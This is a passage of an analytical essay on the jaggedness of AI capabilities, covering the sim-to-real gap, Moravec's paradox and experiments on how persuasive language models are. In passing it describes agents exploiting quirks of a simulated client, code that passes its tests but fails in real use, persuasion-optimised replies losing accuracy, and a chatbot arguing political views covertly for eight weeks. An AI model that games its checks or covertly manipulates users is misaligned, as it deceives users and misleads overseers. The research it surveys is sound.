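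Roboticists speak of a sim-to-real gap when a skill learned in simulation works less well in the real world. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues that AI improves fast where this gap is small, a factor that Karpathy's requirements leave out. Go has exactly the same rules in training as in a game against a person. A programming language also has precise rules, so a program that works in training will usually work elsewhere. In mathematics, developers use Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and human mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that passes.

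Lee thinks most office work lacks this advantage because it involves other people. A developer could build a simulated client, have an agent negotiate with it a million times, and reward the agent for each signed contract. This would meet all of Karpathy's requirements, but the agent might learn to exploit quirks that only the simulated client has, and then fail with a real one.

Language models' progress in mathematics gives some support to the emphasis on practice. Lee recalls that the models struggled with basic arithmetic four years earlier, while in 2026 they solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Arithmetic's evolutionary age was effectively the same at both times, so it can't explain the improvement. In between, developers added a great deal of practice on problems with checkable answers, but they also built larger models and gave them more time to reason. The history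 alone can't separate the effects of these changes.

Even in programming, work can pass its tests and still fail in use. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, describes an agent that tried to match customers' payments to their accounts by email address. The code is plausible and would pass any test suite in which every test customer had only one address, but it fails when a real customer pays with one address and logs in with another.

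Unlike many others, Lee does not expect AI to cause massive disruption in professions outside programming and mathematics in 2027 or 2028. If it transforms law or sales by then, either someone will have found a way to simulate clients faithfully or the sim-to-real gap matters less than he thinks.

### Walking before hammering

The two accounts conflict most clearly over robots. The robotics company Figure rewarded a simulated robot for getting around, collecting what the company described as years' worth of practice in a few hours. A real robot then walked without further adjustment. Lee contrasts this with hammering a nail, where a simulation has to reproduce the forces and friction between hand and hammer, and a slight error can produce a technique that works only in the simulation.

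Lee's illustration comes from a 2017 experiment with a simulated hand. The hand held a hammer awkwardly after learning by trial and error alone, and did better when the researchers added human demonstrations. This happened inside the simulation, so it is not an example of a skill failing to transfer. It supports the view that having a record to imitate is important at least as much as it supports his point about fidelity.

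Kai Williams, Lee's colleague, describes the contrast in more detail in Understanding AI (2026). At a competition in Beijing in 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has. The fastest robot the year before took more than 20 seconds. In January 2026 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of challenges that included making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Williams knew of no announced solution to any of them.

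The company Physical Intelligence had already demonstrated 10 of the 15 tasks on Holson's earlier, easier list. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, its researchers guided the robot through 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. The robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks and succeeded 52% of the time.

If older skills are harder to reproduce, robots should have learned to hammer before they learned to walk, because vertebrates have walked on land for more than 350 million years and the oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. A defender of the evolutionary account could reply that hammering depends on grasping, which is much older than tools, and that our ancestors began walking on two legs only several million years ago. That would make the two skills closer in age, but it still gives no reason to expect robots to walk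 first.

The training account does give one. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Williams that "the floor doesn't do anything". But a hammer, a rope or a half-full glass of wine moves when the robot touches it, and each responds differently. The floor's stillness had also helped engineers who used no simulated practice of this kind. Honda's ASIMO robot was walking in 2000 under hand-written control programs. Easy simulation sped up progress on walking, but part of the explanation is that walking on firm ground is a simpler physics problem.

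The robots had mastered only the part of walking that needs the least visual correction. Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, pointed out at an event covered by Fortune (2025) that a robot skipping along a pavement interacts only with the ground. On stairs, a person constantly uses vision to correct their movements, as they do when picking up a bottle.

The missing record of manual work is very large. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told The Robot Report that robots lack about 100,000 years' worth of data. Companies pay people to operate robots like puppets, but eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data. If Goldberg means years of continuous recording, the total is 876 million hours, which 10,000 operators working eight hours every day would need 30 years to produce. That estimate may be too pessimistic. In August 2026 the company Generalist announced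 a model that could complete a new task after one human demonstration, which suggests that a robot with enough general training may need only a small record of each new task.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table below gives both answers where the evolutionary prediction depends on how we date a skill. "Early" and "late" refer only to the order in which machines should become good at these tasks.

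| Task | Evolutionary account | Training account | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Late if dated by the ability to read other people; early if dated by language | Early: a huge written record, and a judge can quickly tell whether a text convinces | **Yes**, if dated by reading people |
| Programming | Early: far too recent for natural selection | Early: public code and test suites | No |
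| Proofs | Early: abstract reasoning is recent | Early: textbooks and proof checkers | No |
| Walking | Late: very old and vital for survival | Early on firm ground: little useful text, but faithful simulation | **Yes** |
| Grasping | Late: old and vital for survival | Late: few recordings of touch and force, and poor simulation | No |
| Driving | Late: depends on old abilities to see and anticipate | Late: many camera recordings, but other road users are hard to simulate | No |
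| Running a business for months | Early if dated by the work; late if dated by the abilities beneath it | Late: a patchy record and slow, noisy verdicts | **Yes**, if dated by the work |

Both accounts predict the most impressive successes of recent AI, programming and proofs, so these successes are not evidence for one over the other. Neither is the slow progress on driving, which both accounts also predict. Waymo had been testing cars on public roads for more than 15 years when Williams counted 11 cities with its driverless taxis.

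The business row matters most for the claim that models talk well and act badly. To explain weak agents at all, a defender of the evolutionary account must judge how old business work is by the age of the abilities it relies on. The evolutionary account then makes the same prediction as the training account, so an agent that ruins a shop isn't evidence for either explanation over the other.

Two tasks of equal length would make a better test. Suppose one agent spends 40 hours rewriting a program that has a thorough test suite, and another spends 40 hours arranging a trade fair with exhibitors it has never dealt with. Both jobs are recent in evolutionary terms, but both require the old abilities to keep a goal in mind, notice failures and recover from them. If agents are weak because they lack those abilities, they should struggle with both jobs. The training account predicts that they will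 do much better on the program. Some of that gap could still come from the exhibitors, because dealing with strangers draws on old social abilities, so a careful experiment would also include a long solitary task that is hard to check. The training account also predicts that language models will be weak at controlling robots, because reading about grasping doesn't give them practice at it.

### The danger of explaining everything

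Unless someone measures the written record and the difficulty of judging beforehand, the training account can fit any outcome. For example, a journal's referees can take months to check a mathematical proof, while a computer can often check one written in Lean in seconds. In 2015 a forecaster could have called proofs hard to judge because of the referees, or easy because proof checkers already existed. Walking has the same problem. Almost nothing useful about balance exists in text, so a forecaster who gave more weight to the written record would have predicted that walking would come late.

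Wei's law is also hard to refute. He says that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify", so anyone can declare an unsolved task impossible. For thousands of known problems, called NP-complete, a proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one appears to be extremely hard in the worst case. Easy checking reduces the effort of practice but doesn't guarantee that practice will succeed.

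Wei's evidence for the law is also selective. He observes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so the tasks most likely to contradict the law rarely get benchmarks.

Karpathy's 2026 summary, which he had a language model write from a talk and posted after reading, makes the account even more flexible. It gives a rough formula in which a model's strength at a task depends on verifiability multiplied by training attention, data coverage and economic value. The additions are reasonable, since GPT-4 may have improved at chess mainly because OpenAI put more chess into its training data. But if models do badly at a checkable task, a defender can now say that developers gave it too little attention, and if they do well at an uncheckable one, that the data were good.

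A forecaster could avoid this by recording a few figures for each skill before the results are in: how many hours of it exist in usable recordings, how much money and time one verdict takes, and how often the cheap verdict agrees with a careful one. These figures are much easier to get than a measure of how strongly natural selection acted on a skill. The forecast would also need a rule for skills that meet only one of the conditions, since walking and Go show that cheap practice can sometimes make up for a missing record. The forecaster would have to choose the tasks without regard to whether a test for them already existed.

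## Whether easy and hard really are reversed

Both accounts try to explain a reversal that may not exist. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026) describes a test that would settle the question, which is to measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot one against the other. Narayanan says nobody has done this. He is attacking the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa, a much broader claim than Moravec's sentence about checkers and one-year-olds.

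Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups:

- easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe;
- hard for both, such as identifying hit songs, predicting share prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts;
- easy for people but hard for AI, such as playing soccer;
- hard for people but easy for AI, such as searching the web.

He argues that AI researchers find only the last two groups interesting. Programmers solve thousands of tasks from the first group every day and treat them as routine, and there has been almost no progress on the second. Researchers are interested in soccer because people show that it can be done, and in web search because it saves people so much work.

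A related argument on the forum LessWrong is that the apparent reversal comes from selective memory. People remember surprising results and forget the ones they expected, such as computers adding single digits easily or struggling to find the shortest route through many cities. On this view, a task that is easy for people could be easy or hard for a computer, so difficulty is not reversed between them. Even this weaker claim is a useful warning against assuming that computers can easily do whatever a child can.

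### How leaving tasks out creates a reversal

Suppose we rate 100 tasks from 1 to 10 for how hard they are for people, and again for how hard they are for machines, with exactly one task for each combination of ratings. The two ratings are then unrelated, so their correlation is zero. (A correlation of 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly, and −1 that one falls as the other rises.)

Now we drop the 25 tasks rated 5 or less on both scales and the 25 rated 6 or more on both. Of the 50 that remain, half average 3 for people and 8 for machines, and the other half average 8 for people and 3 for machines. Each average is 2.5 points from the overall mean of 5.5, and the two averages in each half are on opposite sides of it, so the covariance is −2.5 × 2.5 = −6.25. The variance of each scale is still 8.25, so the correlation is −6.25 / 8.25, or about −0.76, even though no task's ratings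 have changed.

If the filter were milder, and researchers still discussed one in five of the tasks that we dropped, the correlation would be about −0.5. With the original filter, it would stay at −0.76 even if the dropped tasks had outnumbered the others by ten to one, because the filter removes all of them. Famous examples can therefore show a strong reversal even if most tasks are either easy for both people and machines or hard for both.

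According to *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), researchers also filter or rebuild benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, around the items that remain hard for models. If we kept only the 50 tasks in the grid that are hard for machines, 25 of them would be easy for people, and each of those would look like a new case of Moravec's paradox.

### Comparing difficulty question by question

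Researchers have made something like Narayanan's plot for a few narrow kinds of task by comparing how often people and models get each question wrong. A complete reversal would give a correlation of −1.

Medical exams are convenient for comparing what is hard for students with what is hard for models, because examiners record how candidates did. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* covers two exams with more than 3,200 questions each and reports correlations of 0.32 and 0.33 between the two kinds of difficulty. If both roughly follow a bell curve, then for two questions picked at random, the one that is harder for students is also harder for models about 61 times in 100. That figure would be 50 if the difficulties were unrelated and 0 if they were completely reversed.

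A smaller study of a Polish exam for anaesthetists, *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, found correlations of 0.36 and 0.35 in two sittings of 120 questions. Models were right 66.3% of the time on questions most candidates got wrong, and 87.4% of the time on the rest. But *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT*, which used orthopaedic questions, found no meaningful correlation for any model.

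Results outside medicine are similar. In the New York Times' Spelling Bee, players make words from a small set of letters. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used data from 10,000 players per puzzle and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of competition mathematics problems and models' error rates. For deliberately confusing code, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.30 between human programmers and reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Other models' failures were not significantly related to people's.

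*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found the weakest agreement between human and model difficulty. It used the results of thousands of models to estimate how hard the questions in six benchmarks are for models, then compared those estimates with signs of human difficulty such as school grade and expert ratings. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. However, these signs are people's guesses about difficulty, not records of which questions people got wrong.

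These studies found weak agreement or none, but nothing close to a reversal. The true agreement may be somewhat stronger than the figures suggest. Exam boards tend to avoid questions that everyone or nobody can answer, which removes many of the cases where people and models would agree. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) also points out that a model may get nearly everything right, which leaves too little variation in its results to show which questions are harder.

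However, these studies compare questions within one kind of task, while the paradox is about differences between kinds of task. The chess positions that are hardest for a person could also be hardest for a robot, and likewise for floors to cross, even if the robot were far better than the person at chess and far worse at crossing floors.

### Comparing different kinds of task

Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. They timed the people and counted the tokens that the models produced while working. For both groups, arithmetic took the least effort, and puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids took the most. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the correlation between time and tokens as 0.97 across the seven types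 and 0.57 on average within a type.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that models may have learned to write more about problems that look hard. When they changed how much one model wrote, or stopped it from writing out its reasoning, its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. Hu and Wang replied with a finer test on arithmetic, in which more complex problems took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons.

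Whether the same problems take more effort for both people and models matters more to the paradox than why they do. But spending more effort on a problem is not the same as getting it wrong. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that models spend more tokens on a problem when they get it wrong than when they get it right, whereas people spend less time on the ones they get wrong. The seven types of on-screen puzzle also don't test walking or grasping.

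*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing models on a fair sample of work. It uses 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. For each task, experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept a model's answer without edits. Across 41 models, 60% of the answers passed. The pass rate fell by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person, a much smaller drop than METR measured for agents on software tasks. This is again the opposite of a reversal, because models did slightly worse on the tasks that take people longer.

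The researchers also filtered this sample, keeping only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time and leaving out purely physical work. That removes most of the tasks Moravec was talking about. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) includes physical jobs and scores about 19,000 O\*NET tasks, but nobody attempted any of them. Instead, three language models rated each task on traits drawn from Erdil's theory, such as how much people vary in their ability to do it and how much training data exists. Because the resulting ranking is a prediction from the paradox, it cannot confirm the paradox. The ranking also fits poorly with the modern claim, because it rates online merchants among the occupations most open to automation, and running a shop is the sort of job that agents are supposed to do badly.

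### Who chose the examples of talking and acting?

The claim that models talk well and act badly also divides tasks into four groups, since both talking and acting can go well or badly. The anecdotes of early 2025 covered only talking that went well and acting that went badly. Barnett's stuck browser and the Pokémon game came up in conversations about why agents were weak, and the password puzzles came from Fraser, who studies what language models cannot do. None of these people set out to count how often agents succeeded.

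Verbal tasks that models do badly are easy to find. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked models to predict how hard questions from a reading and writing test would be. All of them struggled to identify the hard questions. GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were, and the older GPT-4.1 made the best predictions. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combines results from many studies of marking short answers, found that agreement among human markers did not predict how well models would do. It attributes models' failures partly to children's unusual spelling.

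Language models are fluent, but *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models often use grammatical constructions that people rarely write and have trouble following. It suggests that training for programming and mathematics may be partly responsible, since that training does not reward readability. If so, some of the training that improved models as agents also made their writing worse.

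In all three cases the model has to anticipate or interpret another person, whether a test-taker, a child or a reader. That fits the suggestion that judging other people is an old and difficult skill. But these cases were found because someone was studying failures, so they are no more representative than Barnett's browser example.

Examples also go out of date. Researchers had reported that people understood short puzzle statements better than every model tested, including GPT-4. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* repeated the comparison in December 2025 with two reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, and both did better than people. Writers also disagree about which tasks are hard for AI. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists socialising, along with grasping, as easy for people and hard for AI, whereas the modern claim treats conversation as easy for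 AI.

### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

Narayanan also denies that reasoning was ever easy for machines in general. Symbolic programs of the 1970s worked in closed domains, such as chess, where someone can specify every rule, but they failed on messier problems. IBM's Watson later did well in narrow demonstrations but disappointed in real use. He concludes that reasoning able to replace human expertise in open domains such as law or scientific research is "still very much unsolved".

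Ten months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, which accepted every step.

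Checking a Lean proof is a closed task, like checking a chess move, but finding a proof is open-ended. A chess player chooses from a few dozen legal moves, while a mathematician has no list of ideas to try on a problem that has gone unsolved for 167 years. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting in which two ideas could be combined. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end, so it contributed to the open-ended part of the task, though it did not work alone.

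"Closed" can therefore mean either that the possible moves are known in advance or that a fixed procedure decides whether the result is right. The proof shows that AI no longer needs a known set of moves to do scientific research, at least in mathematics and with an expert's guidance. But a fixed procedure could still decide whether the proof was right, so Narayanan's claim holds up best for work that is closed in neither sense.

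Mathematicians have plenty of such work left. McBurnett (2026) says in *After the heroes* that nobody has read the whole proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Another mathematician, Terence Tao, wants the field to give less credit for proving things first and more for digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and finding better versions. Proof checkers can't determine whether an explanation helps anyone understand a proof.

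Law, Narayanan's other example, had the lowest pass rate of any field in Mertens and colleagues' survey, at 49.8%. "Unsolved" is a crude description of law when workers would have accepted half the answers without changes, especially since the figure averages over 41 models, many of them old or small. Still, replacing a lawyer takes more than producing acceptable documents one at a time.

The Riemann hypothesis also bears on who picks the examples. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky grants that after earlier successes one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easier for it. But people had been naming this problem in advance for decades, so it was not chosen as an example afterwards. Still, a single success doesn't show how often AI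 would succeed on problems of that kind. In January 2026 the hypothesis belonged in Narayanan's second group, with the undeciphered scripts. By December anyone could cite it as something hard for people that AI can do, so a task can become an example of the paradox just because AI has improved.

### What a biased sample can still show

Several readers defended the paradox in the comments on Narayanan's essay in AI as Normal Technology. One wrote that it was "never meant to be exhaustive" and only pointed out the irony that a simple computer can play chess, while filling a dishwasher is hard for it. This reply is fair, because an engineer planning a household robot benefits from knowing that the steps people find too obvious to mention have caused the most trouble, even if computers do many other obvious things easily.

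The famous examples cannot establish that pattern by themselves. If people discuss only mismatches, every task they mention that is easy for people will be hard for machines, whether or not it is physical. A better test would take all the tasks people find easy and compare the physical ones with the rest. If machines failed at 40 out of 50 ordinary physical tasks but only 5 out of 50 ordinary clerical ones, the pattern would be real and useful whatever the correlation across all tasks.

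Another reader complained that Narayanan uses "hard" to mean at least three things: difficult to learn, time-consuming, and unpleasant. This reader considers soccer hard for most people and web search easy but tedious. If that is right, soccer is hard for both people and AI and web search is easy for both, so neither is an example of a reversal.

A third reader thought the real contrast was between abstractions and physical reality. A chessboard's state fits into 32 bytes, but no practical amount of storage could fully describe a flower. This contrast gives a reason to expect robots to struggle that does not depend on evolution or on which examples became famous. It explains much less about agents, because a shop's order book and bank balance are far closer to a chessboard than to a flower. An agent's mismanagement of them needs some other explanation.

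## Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion experiments are a more reliable measure of how well language models talk than the anecdotes of early 2025. Researchers randomly assign each participant to a conversation with a model, a human persuader or a control partner, and ask for the participant's opinion before and after. Strictly, persuasion is slightly more than a verbal task, because success depends on its effect on another person. But a typical conversation lasts only a few messages, so the task is much closer to writing a letter than to running a shop.

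### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the models against their strongest human competitors so far. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, a persuader argued for one side of a UK policy question, typically for about 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

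The models shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of human persuaders had a smaller effect:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
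| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by no more than chance could explain.

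The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. Canvassers probably learn their trade in person, so they may have been less persuasive when typing.

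Language models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, conversations with a model raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. The video on the other issue, the minimum wage, failed to play, so Chen, Kalla and Le used an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the models. The videos lasted at most a minute, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words, so some of the difference may reflect how much argument people received.

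### Speed, length and the number of claims

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The models averaged 294 words and answered in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and these models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (margin of error about ±1.7).

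Writing more and faster therefore seems to explain why the models won, but not how a model writing about 50 words at a time could equal some of the best debaters in the world. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The chat software may have slowed people down as well, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner who could paste in ready-made paragraphs might close part of the gap.

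The researchers think the extra words helped because they contained more factual claims. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted models. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

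The debaters' figures complicate this explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. They then tied with the restricted model, which made about 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the model should have won, so the debaters apparently persuaded more per claim.

Earlier experiments had already suggested that information makes models persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with about 77,000 people. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested. Similarly, in *Just the Facts* (2026), participants whose conspiracy beliefs had weakened after talking to a model mostly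 credited its facts, evidence and logic.

However, the advice to use facts does not help every model. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the information prompt, its persuasive effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0 points, although the same prompt seemed to help Claude and Grok. The researchers also rated nearly 4,800 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people changed their views, while suggesting a concrete action had the strongest association. These associations do not show that the techniques caused the change, because a model may suggest an action when someone already seems to be changing their mind.

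Facts also seem less important when the aim is to get someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models asked people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who already had.

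Fast recall is therefore a good explanation for the models' lead in arguments about policy, but a weaker one for their success at getting people to do things.

### What judging and training contributed

The *Science* experiments also tested whether a model becomes more persuasive when its replies can be judged with little effort. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade someone, along with the resulting changes in opinion. The reward model predicts from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion will move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion furthest.

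This raised the effect of two openly available models by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o that was probably far larger. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing in pretraining would add only 1.6 points. The reward model added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

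The verdicts used to train the reward model were cheap to collect. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so at $20 an hour, participants' time would cost $3 per conversation, or about $170,000 for all 56,283. Once trained, the reward model can also score new replies without more participants.

In the same experiments, training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added 0.3 points, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. But the smaller model had already moved people by about 6 points before it was trained specifically to persuade. Most of its final ability therefore came from pretraining and general practice at conversation, as the condition about written records would suggest.

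Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the opposite pattern. They trained a small model first on conspiracy websites, then to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. The 835 participants read texts on ten political questions that the model had written at different stages of training. Imitation increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest effect, while the preference stage added only 0.03.

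The difference may come from the models' starting points. A model that has just learned to write like a conspiracy website has more to gain from copying good arguments than one that has already practised ordinary conversation. The preference stage also reused the arguments from the imitation stage, so the model had little new to learn from it. In the *Science* experiments, by contrast, the reward model judged each possible reply to a particular person. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their plans, and they found that GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the larger experiments. Their result is a reason not to assume that every kind of preference training makes models persuasive, but it is weak evidence against the usefulness of easily obtained judgments in general.

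Even in a short conversation, the outcome does not show which message changed the person's mind. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to solve this in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* by training a persuader against a simulated listener. After every turn, they infer the listener's current beliefs from the probabilities inside the simulating model and use these inferred beliefs as rewards. This makes feedback easy to obtain, but the simulated listener, like the simulated client, may not change its beliefs as a real person would.

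### Convincing before accurate

The *Science* experiments partly support the prediction that training makes models convincing before it makes them accurate. Choosing replies by their predicted persuasive effect lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI changed the model's later training between versions but did not disclose how, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

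The false claims do not seem to have increased persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its output contained more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a persuader under pressure to produce many facts gets more of them wrong. If so, accuracy can fall when the judge rewards the number of claims without checking them, even if nobody rewards falsehood itself.

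### Did the models need an old social skill?

Information about the listener made models only 0.4 points more persuasive in the *Science* experiments, which suggests that persuasion doesn't depend mainly on reading other people. Some models were given the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also given details such as age and political party. Prompts to appeal to the listener's values, or to draw out their experiences without judging them, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

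In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with experts, most human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, but their conversations were no more persuasive than those of the other human persuaders. Participants in the donation experiment rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

These results count against the view that persuasion had to come late because it is an old skill, and against a prediction one could draw from Mercier and Sperber's theory, that persuasive argument would be harder for machines than formal logic. But a defender of the evolutionary account can reply that a typed conversation with a stranger hardly tests the old skill. The persuader cannot see the stranger's face or hear their voice, has no reputation with them and will never need their help. I expect a good judge of character to do better with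 a colleague of ten years than with an anonymous survey participant, and these experiments did not test that.

The training account predicted early success at persuasion, and in the experiments both the written record and quick verdicts were useful. But the evolutionary account also predicts early success if persuasion is dated by the age of language, so early success isn't evidence for the training account over that version.

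### How much depends on the measurement

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. These experiments mostly measured what people thought or did a few minutes after a paid conversation.

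The results also depend on the model. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly and paid human persuaders to steer them towards particular answers. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time with a human. But Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' did not. A follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, but no new human persuaders, produced different results.

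Models have done better in other repeated contests. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), they outperformed human persuaders over several rounds with feedback, but participants lost trust in a model that was only sometimes helpful. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people are harder to persuade when they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

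Automated tests, in which another model usually plays the listener or the judge, give conflicting results about which models are persuasive. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie ran nine such tests on the same 15 models, and seven different models came first in at least one. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25. One reason is that some models refuse to manipulate people, which counts as a failure to persuade in these tests. Experiments with real people therefore deserve more weight in comparisons of models' persuasiveness.

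### Persuading someone over weeks

Persuading someone over a long campaign would be an agentic task. The persuader would have to remember what the person had said, notice when an approach was failing, and choose when to raise the subject again. They would also have to leave it alone at times, since even a salesperson who has won the argument can lose the customer by calling too often.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closest to testing this at scale. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another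 group had a single open conversation about the policy at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

The covert chatbot had few openings to discuss basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to prompt such discussions. But the shortage of openings doesn't fully explain the results, because the third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Even so, users in the covert group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

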